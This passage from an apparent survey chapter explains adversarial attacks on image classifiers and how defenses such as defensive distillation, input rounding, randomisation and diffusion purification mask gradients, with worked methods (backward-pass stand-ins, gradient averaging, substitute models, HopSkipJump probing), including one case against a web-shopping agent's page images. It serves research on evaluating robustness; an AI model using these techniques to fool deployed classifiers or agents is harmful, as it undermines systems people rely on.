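Katzir and Elovici argued that an attacker had never needed anything so elaborate. They start from the same derivative, probability minus target. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, whose probability in a distilled network is almost exactly 1, so the derivative is almost zero. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong class such as fox. The network gives fox a probability near 0 and the attacker's target for it is 1, so the derivative is close to -1, its largest possible magnitude.

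They tested this on MNIST reduced to two digits, with a network distilled at a temperature of 30. The fast gradient sign method and its version with many small steps both failed. The targeted forms of both succeeded, although they are simpler and older than Carlini and Wagner's attacks. JSMA is also targeted, but half of each step is meant to lower the probability of the correct class. There is no gradient to follow for that half, so the attack stops early.

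This seems inconsistent with Carlini and Wagner's report that an older targeted attack, which minimizes the same cross-entropy loss, also failed because its gradient was zero. The difference may lie in how a program computes the loss. If it first computes the probability of fox, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm, no usable gradient remains. If it computes the logarithm directly from the logits, the loss in the two-class example is 600 and the gradient is still usable. Neither paper settles whether this is the cause. Carlini and Wagner also noted that dividing the logits by $T$ did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and that they could not explain why.

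Katzir and Elovici claimed more than their argument supports. They described distillation as highly effective against untargeted attacks, but their proof covers only attacks that follow the loss for the correct class. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can run a targeted attack against each class and keep the closest result. They also concluded that a network would lose its ability to learn if it blocked targeted attacks, because learning and targeted attacks depend on the same gradient. Like Guo and colleagues, they treated a usable gradient as a vulnerability.

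### Transfer from ordinary networks

Experiments supported Goodfellow and Papernot's remark that transferred examples often fool distilled networks. In their work on hosted models, Papernot and colleagues trained MNIST networks with distillation at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on an ordinary substitute model. They concluded that defending against extremely small perturbations was less promising than defending against larger ones.

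Carlini and Wagner made transfer more reliable by raising $\kappa$ in their formula, which requires the target class to score higher than every other class by a larger margin on the network used to build the example. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly every example transferred once $\kappa$ reached about 20. From an ordinary network to a distilled one, $\kappa$ had to reach 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

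### The authors' replies and the revised method

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) defended the method with a new experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a short report dated July 19, 2016. They ran the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test pictures, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03 percent of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5 percent of the time against one distilled at a temperature of 100. The report does not mention Carlini and Wagner's attack. The experiment showed that the defense also worked against another published attack, but that attack needs the same vanished gradient, so the result could not show whether the adversarial examples were gone.

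In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) changed their position and accepted that attackers could evade the original method, both by transfer and by Carlini and Wagner's optimization. They attributed the success of the optimization attack to gradient masking, writing that the defense destroys gradients "instead of reducing the model's error". Their revised version keeps the two rounds of training but leaves the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the raised temperature behind the original results.

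It works as follows:

1. Train the first network in the ordinary way.
2. Run it 20 times on each training picture, each time switching off a random selection of its units (a technique called dropout). Measure how much the logits vary between runs, as an estimate of the network's uncertainty.
3. Give each picture a new label that splits the probability between its correct class and an extra "outlier" class. The more uncertain the first network was, the more goes to the outlier class.
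4. Train the second network on these labels, with an added penalty meant to resist small perturbations.

The second network can therefore handle an adversarial example correctly in two ways, by recovering the original class or by labeling the picture an outlier. Papernot and McDaniel tested it only on MNIST. The network's accuracy was 97.28 percent, compared with 98.41 percent for the same design without the defense, and it rejected fewer than 1 percent of unaltered pictures. Three attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, fooled the undefended network more than 90 percent of the time. The second network correctly handled a large fraction of the fast gradient method and JSMA perturbations with an L2 size below 4, but some settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack still fooled it.

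Their best evidence was a transfer test. They built adversarial examples on undefended networks and on separately trained copies of the defended one, and these examples fooled the defended network about as often as direct attacks did. The original method had failed this kind of test badly, so the result suggests that the revised method depended less on masking. It does not establish robustness, because they used existing attacks without adapting them to the outlier class. They called the evaluation preliminary.

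Later papers mostly used the original defensive distillation method as a test case. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) noted that it could count as gradient masking but gave it a separate entry because it was so popular. Brendel and colleagues listed it with networks whose internal units had become saturated during training, and broke it with an attack that used only the predicted labels. *TEAM* (2020) presents new attacks that do not depend on the softmax gradient and reports that distillation helps only marginally against them. In the same experiment, distillation still protected against JSMA, DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, so a researcher who ran only those attacks in 2020 would have concluded, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016, that the defense was effective.

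## Which other defenses only hid their gradients?

Distillation hid its gradients by producing very large logits. Other defenses hid theirs through rounding, randomness or long chains of computation, and some networks had masked gradients even though nobody had tried to defend them.

### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from the idea that many tiny changes add up in a network that behaves almost linearly. They noted that a biological neuron adds up only about 10 to 100 inputs this way before it switches abruptly, so they trained networks whose units act more like switches. A sigmoid unit, for example, turns its input into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. They added a training penalty that pushed every unit toward the flat parts of its curve, where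 the unit is saturated.

Nayebi and Ganguli tested the networks on MNIST using the fast gradient sign method with an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.25. An ordinary convolutional network classified 5.62 percent of the altered pictures correctly, and one trained on adversarial examples classified 83.83 percent correctly. The saturated network reached 98.45 percent without training on any adversarial examples, and it lost almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures. Nayebi and Ganguli found that a picture's pixels could change a lot while the output probabilities barely changed. They thought this explained the robustness, but distilled networks have similarly flat probabilities, and their decision boundaries are still close to the original pictures.

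Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated network and found that 98.2 percent of the gradient's entries were exactly zero. For 97.9 percent of the pictures, every entry was zero, so the fast gradient sign method left those pictures unchanged.

A single sigmoid unit shows how this happens. If its input is 40, its output is about 4 × 10^-18 below 1, too small a difference for a 32-bit number to represent, so the computer stores exactly 1. It then calculates the slope as the output times one minus the output, and gets exactly 0. If the attacker divides the input by four, the output is 0.99995, still close to 1, but the slope is about 0.00005, so the attacker gets a nonzero gradient.

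Brendel and Bethge made this kind of change to every unit, but only while computing the gradient. When they tested the resulting pictures on the original network, its accuracy under the one-step attack fell from 96.6 to 1.7 percent. In a network with a different type of unit, the softmax had saturated instead. Scaling down the logits, as Carlini and Wagner had done for distillation, lowered that network's accuracy from 98.0 to 8.4 percent. Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they concluded only that the original robustness might be a numerical effect and that nobody had yet shown otherwise.

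### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues wanted to know how common such cases were. They took all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a formal proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of those completely and one partly, keeping to the perturbation sizes that each paper had claimed to withstand. They named three ways in which a defense can obfuscate its gradient:

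- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defense contains a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defense makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously, because the defense runs a very long chain of computations.

| Defense | Dataset | Obfuscated gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
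|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
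| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

The permitted perturbations differ between rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the defenses. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a detector, and its authors said privately that they had not intended it as a defense. Athalye and colleagues bypassed it without repairing any gradient, by building examples that the undefended classifier misclassified with high confidence.

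### A stand-in for a rounding step

Guo and colleagues transform the input before classifying it, and one of their simpler transformations reduces the number of brightness levels in the picture. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.031. Backpropagation multiplies the classifier's gradient by the slope of the rounding step, which is zero except at the jumps between levels, as in SafetyNet, so the attack gets a gradient of zero and never starts.

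Athalye and colleagues called their repair backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the defense unchanged on the forward pass, which computes the output, and replaces the troublesome step on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The replacement is a similar function with a usable slope. Since rounding returns roughly what it receives, the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that it returns exactly what it receives, which gives it a slope of 1. If $g$ is the rounding step, $f$ the classifier and $\hat{x}$ the current picture, the approximation is

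$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture and uses it to change the unrounded one. The next table shows three invented pixels, each moved by the full 0.031 in the direction the stand-in gives.

| Value | Rounded | Gradient through rounding | Gradient with stand-in | New value | Rounded again | Approximate change in loss |
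|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.561 | 0.6 | +0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.531 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 0.6 | 0 | -0.2 | 0.539 | 0.5 | +0.02 |

The change to the pixel at 0.50 has no effect after rounding, but the other two pixels change by 0.1, more than they would without rounding. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 31 percent of them are close enough to a rounding threshold in the useful direction for the attack to move them across it. Each of those changes by 0.1, so the average useful change is 0.031 per pixel, the same as without rounding. Rounding to tenths therefore does not, on average, weaken the attack against a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values.

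Rounding does help when most values lie far from a rounding threshold. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes most changes smaller than 0.5.

The stand-in's gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attack also works better when the real defense stays on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack did not work at all against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

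The stand-in with a slope of 1 was enough to defeat reduced brightness levels and JPEG compression. Quilting and total variance minimization are also random, so Athalye and colleagues attacked them by combining a stand-in with averaging. Guo and colleagues' strongest versions had kept more than 60 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly classified. The new attack cut that to 0 percent, even at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered, and every picture got the wrong class the attacker had chosen.

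Thermometer encoding needs a different stand-in, because its output does not resemble its input. It turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 in a ten-level version. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a reported accuracy of 80 percent at an L-infinity size of 0.031. The new attack lowered this to 30 percent, whereas adversarial training alone kept about 50 percent. The encoding had made the network less robust, because it had been trained against an attack that was too weak to find its mistakes.

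### Averaging over random choices

One of the two ImageNet defenses resized each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels on a side, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible versions. A gradient computed on one version points partly in a direction that helps an attack only on that version.

The defense's authors had tried attacking a small, fixed set of versions together, which left the classifier with 32.8 percent accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more versions as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbations from this weaker attack fitted the fixed set too closely. They drew fresh versions at every step and averaged the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation. It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

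$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

Here $t$ is one random transformation and $T$ is the distribution the defense draws it from. Averaging the gradient over a sample of draws mostly cancels the parts that depend on a single draw, leaving an estimate of a direction that works across draws. Accuracy fell to 0.0 percent, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong all ten times.

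Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units inside the network. The original tests used only a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each one, reduced the network's accuracy to 0 percent with perturbations of size 0.031.

### A change of variables

Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network trained to produce pictures of digits from a short list of numbers, $z$. Given a picture to classify, the defense searches for the $z$ whose generated digit $G(z)$ is closest to that picture, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. The search takes many steps, and backpropagating through all of them gives a gradient that vanishes or explodes.

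The attacker can avoid the search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. A perfect search would return such a picture unchanged, because it is already a generated picture. The attacker therefore adjusts $z$ until $G(z)$ looks like the original digit but the classifier mislabels it. The gradient then passes only through the generator and the classifier, which are both ordinary networks. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples of this kind close to the original digits.

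This defeats Defense-GAN in principle, but the search it actually runs is imperfect and does not always return the attacker's picture unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had to use a stand-in for the search, and their attack succeeded on only 45 percent of pictures. Its failure on the other 55 percent does not show that those pictures were safe.

PixelDefend uses the same idea with a different model, replacing each picture with a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper reported 46 percent accuracy and dismissed attacks through the whole defense as too hard to compute. An attack that approximated the replacement step on the backward pass lowered accuracy to 9 percent.

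### The two defenses with usable gradients

The two defenses that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one trains on pictures from a many-step gradient attack, so that the network learns to classify the worst perturbations the attack can find:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $J$ for the loss. Athalye and colleagues' attacks reduced this network's accuracy to 47 percent with perturbations of size 0.031, which did not contradict the claims made for it. Cascade adversarial training, which takes some of its training examples from a separate network, also held up, although the claims made for it were much weaker. With perturbations of size 0.015, it kept about 15 percent accuracy, compared with more than 70 percent for the stronger method.

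This result serves as a control for the survey. If the new attacks had defeated all nine defenses, they might simply be able to defeat any defense, and the survey would show little about masking in particular. The result also counts against Guo and colleagues' view that a usable gradient is itself a weakness. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study had a usable gradient and needed it for training, because an attack with a useless gradient cannot find the pictures the network needs to learn from. Adding PixelDefend to this network did not make it more robust.

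Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that training against L-infinity perturbations gives only limited protection against perturbations measured in other norms.

### Masking that nobody designed

Label smoothing is a common technique that trains a network to be less than fully confident. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022), apparent robustness was highest when a CIFAR-10 network was trained to give the correct class a probability of only 0.25 and each of the nine other classes 0.083. To match those probabilities, the correct class's logit needs to be only 1.1 higher than the others.

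Naseer and colleagues combined smoothing with a low-compute form of adversarial training, which shifts each picture at random and then takes a single gradient step. Against a 20-step attack, the network had 0 percent accuracy without smoothing and about 75 percent with enough of it. Smoothing changed accuracy much less when they trained on a ten-step attack.

They argued that smoothing flattens the loss only close to the training images, so an attack that starts there gets a poor direction from the gradient, even though adversarial examples remain a little farther out. Distillation produced flat regions by making the network overconfident, whereas smoothing makes it underconfident. They attacked published defenses that use smoothing in a similar way, taking part of the attack's direction from a second, unmasked network, and the defenses' accuracy dropped significantly.

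Naseer and colleagues warned that such defenses can pass the checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues proposed. Researchers still use those checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its network's accuracy falls as attacks grow larger or take more steps, and treats this as a sign that there is no masking, though it also tests the network against a standard set of stronger attacks.

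Gradient masking can also appear in an undefended network. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a voting ballot is marked or empty. A white-box attacker is realistic here because American guidelines for voting machines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks.

The task is easy, and some networks became extremely confident. For one picture of a mark, the network ResNet-20 computed logits of 49.2 and -48.6. The smaller probability should have been about 3 × 10^-43, but it was computed as 0, and the larger as exactly 1. Both probabilities then equaled their targets, so the gradient the attack needed was 0, as in a distilled network. A similar picture with logits of 18.5 and -18.1 gave a smaller probability of about 10^-16, which was enough to produce a nonzero gradient.

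Mahmood and colleagues ran the same many-step attack twice, first with the usual cross-entropy loss and then with the difference between the two logits as the loss. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack at three L-infinity perturbation sizes.

| Network and training pictures | Loss the attack used | 4/255 | 16/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
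| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a perturbation size of 255/255, the attacker can turn any picture into any other, so no classifier can have accuracy above zero against a competent attack. The accuracies of 100 and 64.4 percent in the last column must therefore mean that the attack failed. The network trained on clear marks was still robust to small perturbations, since the repaired attack barely affected it at 16/255. Its masked gradient hid its weakness only at large perturbations. The network trained with ambiguous marks, which real voting machines have to handle, was not robust at any size tested.

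Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe gradient masking in models that had no defense. Carlini and Wagner had already measured very small cross-entropy gradients in ordinary MNIST networks, but the attack still worked on those networks.

Spiking neural networks have a similar problem because their units either fire or stay silent. That jump has no useful slope, so researchers train the networks with a smooth substitute for the slope. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attackers who reuse the training substitute may get a weak attack and "a false sense of security". The paper therefore attacks each picture with several substitutes.

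### Cases from 2020 to 2026

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defenses from leading conferences, although their creators had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

Sabre, a defense that filters a picture before classifying it, was published in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. In the paper's evaluation, the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11 percent of the time. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found that the evaluation had misused the backward-pass stand-in, replacing the filter's already useful gradient with a slope of 1. When Carlini deleted the replacement, accuracy under attack fell to 0 percent on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

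The authors then changed the code three times, and Carlini attacked each version:

1. They added a rounding step that was meant to have a usable gradient. Their code returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of the original value. Between jumps the rounded value is constant, so the output fell slightly as the input rose, and the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. With a stand-in for this step, Carlini's attack always succeeded on a CIFAR-10 network that he had trained himself.
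2. They switched to plain rounding with eight levels, which has a gradient of zero, and the defense appeared to have 90 percent accuracy. Carlini left the rounding out while building the examples and put it back to test them. Accuracy was 0 percent.
3. They removed the rounding. The supplied attack now raised accuracy to 100 percent, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

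Carlini did not explain why the reversed steps worked, and the Sabre team did not confirm those last examples, so the only evidence for the fourth break is his. On MNIST, his attack succeeded only 21 percent of the time because the revised defense rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. Researchers had reported in 2017 that rounding alone held attacks to 13 percent, so Sabre had made rounding less effective. The Sabre team replied that they had used the stand-in only to make sure a gradient existed, and that designing attacks against their own defense was outside the paper's scope.

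"Ensemble everything everywhere", another defense from 2024, had better evidence behind it. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds random noise, and combines the class predictions of several layers of the network. The paper showed that if an attacker starts from a blank image and pushes it toward "cat", with no limit on the size of the change, cat-like features appear. This suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

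Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that randomness and the voting rule, CrossMax, both masked the defense's gradients. CrossMax adjusts the layers' scores and then keeps only the third-highest score for each class. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average while building the adversarial examples, then tested the examples on the real defense. They added the other measures one at a time, with an L-infinity perturbation size of 8/255.

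| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples built without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues used a stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, an approach that had largely failed in 2018. It probably worked here because the two versions of the network share all their weights and differ only in how they count the votes. Their figures come from 100 test pictures and vary by about two points between runs, but the drop in accuracy is far larger than that.

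Zhang and colleagues' first report overstated their attack's success. Because of a bug, their code measured each attack stage's size limit from the previous stage's result, so perturbations grew up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, who co-wrote the defense paper, found the error. After the correction, the defense kept a little robustness, though far less than Fort and his co-author had claimed. Zhang and colleagues recommended saving the finished adversarial examples and checking their size with a separate program.

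More recent disputes concern diffusion purification, in which a model trained to remove noise cleans the picture over many steps. Its random choices and long computation both obfuscate the gradient. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attributed much of the defense's reported robustness to incorrect gradients and to tests that cleaned each picture only once. Because the cleaning is random, an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly and needs the defense to fail only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, made the same point about resubmission. They also argued that averaging gradients over all the random choices can give the attacker a poor direction, so they aimed their attack at the vulnerable choices.

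The simpler repairs can fail against a diffusion purifier. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used a separate network to stand in for the purifier left 69 percent accuracy, about the same as adding random noise. A second attack on a weaker version of the purifier, with only nine cleaning steps, lowered the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1 percent, but took two days on two high-end graphics processors. Someone who ran only the first attack could have mistaken its failure for robustness.

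*TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers fell to 0.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak's attack, which makes smooth changes and limits them by how similar the picture looks to the original. The attack doesn't keep its changes within a fixed norm, so that figure isn't comparable with the others in this section. The paper also proposes its own purifier and reports that it resists the attack much better, but other researchers haven't yet tested it as they tested the earlier defenses.

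*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple transformations in a new setting, the page images that a web-shopping agent (an AI system that acts on web pages) takes as input. Against an attacker who did not know the defense, the agent kept 40.0 percent accuracy with JPEG compression and 39.6 percent with added random noise. An attacker who knew the defense lowered these to 8.3 and 12.1 percent. The test covered only 60 pages, and the uncertainty range for the 8.3 percent figure is 1.7 to 16.7 percent, but even 16.7 percent is less than half of 40.0 percent.

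## How can a bare label tell an attacker which way to go?

A label-only attacker learns almost nothing by querying the classifier close to the original picture, because nearly every small change leaves the label the same. But the attacker can use ordinary queries to find the decision boundary, where the label changes. Right next to the boundary, some tiny changes flip the label and others don't, and the attacker can work out a direction by comparing them.

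### What hiding the scores leaves in place

For a picture of a cat, let $S(x)$ be the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit for cat. The classifier is wrong where $S$ is positive and right where it is negative, and the boundary is the surface where $S$ equals zero. Withholding the scores or multiplying every logit by 100, as distillation roughly did, changes no labels, so the boundary stays where it was.

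At each point on a smooth boundary, the direction straight across it toward the wrong label is called the normal, and the gradient of $S$ points the same way. Multiplying $S$ by 100 makes this gradient longer but doesn't change its direction. An attacker who finds the normal from labels therefore gets the same direction as someone who computes it from the original logits. A defense can change this direction only by moving the boundary, which changes the labels of some pictures.

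### Training a copy on the target's labels

Papernot and colleagues never searched for the boundary itself. They trained a substitute network to imitate the target's labels and took gradients from the substitute:

1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind. For a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, they used either 150 MNIST test pictures or 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Submit the pictures to the target and record its labels.
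3. Train the substitute on the labeled pictures.
4. For each picture, compute the substitute's gradient for the label that the target gave. Move every pixel value by 0.1 according to the sign of its entry, add the new picture to the collection, and go back to step 2.

They had first tried making the new pictures by adding random noise, but substitutes trained that way did not learn. The gradient step changes pictures in ways that the substitute's output is sensitive to, and the target's labels for those pictures help more in locating its boundaries. The collection doubles in each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

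The copies were poor classifiers. The substitute that started from MNIST pictures got 81.2 percent of test digits right, and the one that started from trackpad digits got 67.0 percent, while MetaMind's model got 94.97 percent. When Papernot and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method on the two substitutes, with a step of 0.3 per pixel, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24 and 78.72 percent of the altered pictures, respectively. The copy has to match the target on which way to push the pixels, which is easier than matching it on every digit. Papernot and colleagues also compared the gradient signs of several substitutes with those of a target they had trained themselves and found a strong correlation, mostly at the pixels in the middle of the picture, where the digits are.

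Logistic regression substitutes (classifiers that add up weighted pixels) trained with 800 queries produced pictures that models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19 and 88.94 percent of the time, respectively. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, so the Amazon result is weak evidence about deep networks. A network for German traffic signs misclassified between 64 and 69 percent of the pictures altered to fool it.

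Most pictures transferred only when the perturbations were large. On a local MNIST target, 22.35 percent transferred with a step of 0.25, and 85.22 percent with a step of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner's direct attack needed only 0.16 on average, even though it had to reach a particular wrong class. The substitute's design also mattered more than Papernot and colleagues suggested when they called its effect limited. With a step of 0.4, pictures made using substitutes with convolutional layers, which look for the same small pattern everywhere in a picture, transferred 61 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 43 to 54 percent for substitutes without them.

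As the section on distillation described, distillation did not protect against this attack because the substitute never copied the distilled network's flat probabilities. Papernot and colleagues also attacked networks trained on adversarial examples, and compared attacks computed directly on the target with attacks computed on the substitute.

| Step size in training | Step size in the attack | Success of the direct attack | Success through the substitute |
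|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker using the target's own gradient should do at least as well as one using a copy's gradient. In the first two rows, attacks using the copy's gradient did much better, so the target's gradient was misleading. The last two rows show little sign of masking, and the network trained with the larger step resisted these attacks when they stayed within that step.

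Doubling the collection every round requires a large number of queries if the attack runs for many rounds. Papernot and colleagues let the collection double for three rounds, then made new pictures from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round, which cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the same sampling to train both neural networks and logistic regressions as substitutes.

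As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, only the substitute has to be differentiable. The target can be a decision tree, which has no gradient. But trees are hard to copy accurately. After nine rounds, a neural-network substitute matched a decision tree's labels on 62.75 percent of test pictures, compared with 78.01 percent when the target was also a neural network.

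### Halving the line to the original

An attacker who doesn't want to depend on a copy can search for the target's boundary directly. The attacker needs the original picture, say of a cat, and any picture that the classifier labels differently, such as random noise or a photograph of a fox. Blending the two in different proportions gives a line of pictures running from one to the other, and this line must cross the boundary at least once.

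The attacker submits the picture halfway along the line. If its label is "cat", the label changes somewhere in the far half, and otherwise it changes somewhere in the near half. Each further query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the line. HopSkipJump, a later attack that starts each round with this search, stops when the remaining stretch is a fraction $d^{-3/2}$ of the line, where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. That takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, and 26 for a 224-by-224 photograph, with 150,528.

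Flat probabilities like those of a distilled network don't affect this search at all, because it depends only on where the label flips.

If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, which may not be the nearest. It always keeps the misclassified end of the stretch, so the attacker finishes with a misclassified picture. That picture is usually far from the original, because the line to a random picture points in a nearly random direction. The attacker then has to move along the boundary to a point nearer the original.

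### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack uses only labels and finds a direction by trial and error. It starts from a misclassified picture and moves it toward the original, correctly classified one. At each stage it tries a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small step toward the original, and it keeps any step that leaves the label wrong. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the label wrong, so the attack shortens them when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them when half or more do. It stops when the steps toward the original are close to zero. The final perturbations were about as small as those of attacks that use gradients. On CIFAR-10, the median squared change per value was 5.6 millionths, compared with 5.8 for DeepFool and 7.5 for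 Carlini and Wagner's attack, though on MNIST Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were smaller.

### Averaging random probes at the boundary

When a random step in the Boundary Attack fails, the attack throws it away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, saw that a failed step is just as informative as a successful one, since its opposite would probably have worked. Their attack first uses halving to find a point $x$ on the boundary. It then adds $B$ tiny random perturbations $u_1, \dots, u_B$ to that point, one at a time, and queries each result. Write $\phi_b = 1$ if the classifier gets the picture wrong and $\phi_b = -1$ if it still answers "cat". The estimate of the normal is

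$$v = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b$$

The attacker averages the perturbations, keeping those that cross into the wrong label as they are and reversing those that don't. Every term in the average therefore points at least partly toward the wrong-label side.

We can closely approximate how good this estimate is if the boundary is flat, in which case the length of the probes doesn't matter. Let $n$ be the true unit normal, and let each entry of $u_b$ be an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. Each probe then has a component $a_b$ along $n$ and components along the $d - 1$ directions perpendicular to it.

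1. Only $a_b$ decides which side of the boundary the probe lands on, so $\phi_b$ is the sign of $a_b$, and $\phi_b a_b = |a_b|$. Every probe adds a positive amount along the normal, and the average of these amounts is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80.
2. In each of the other directions, the probe's entry has nothing to do with the label, so it is as likely to be positive as negative after the reversal. The average of $B$ such entries typically has size $1/\sqrt{B}$. Over $d - 1$ directions these errors combine to a length of $\sqrt{(d-1)/B}$.
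3. The cosine of the angle between $v$ and $n$ is the length along the normal divided by the total length:

$$\cos(v, n) \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi + (d-1)/B}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{r}{1+r}}, \qquad r = \frac{2B}{\pi d}$$

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the labels contain no noise and the probes start exactly on the boundary.

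The cosine is 1 when the estimate is exactly right and 0 when it points along the boundary and is useless. At a cosine of 0.2, the attacker has to move five times as far as with the true normal. L-infinity attacks use only the signs, so the table also gives the share of entries in $v$ whose sign is right, assuming all pixels matter equally.

| Probes | Cosine, 3,072 values | Signs right, 3,072 values | Cosine, 150,528 values |
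|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 50.6% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 56% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 68% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 93% | 0.20 |

Even after 100 probes, the attacker has only slightly more than half of the signs right. Their estimate is still useful because many tiny changes add up. In the earlier weighted sum over 150,528 pixel values, the label flips at an L2 distance of 0.46 along the exact normal and at about 180 in a typical random direction. Along a normal estimated from 10,000 labels, the label flips at about 2.3. That is a typical change of 0.006 per pixel value, or one and a half steps on a scale of 255.

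### From the normal to a smaller perturbation

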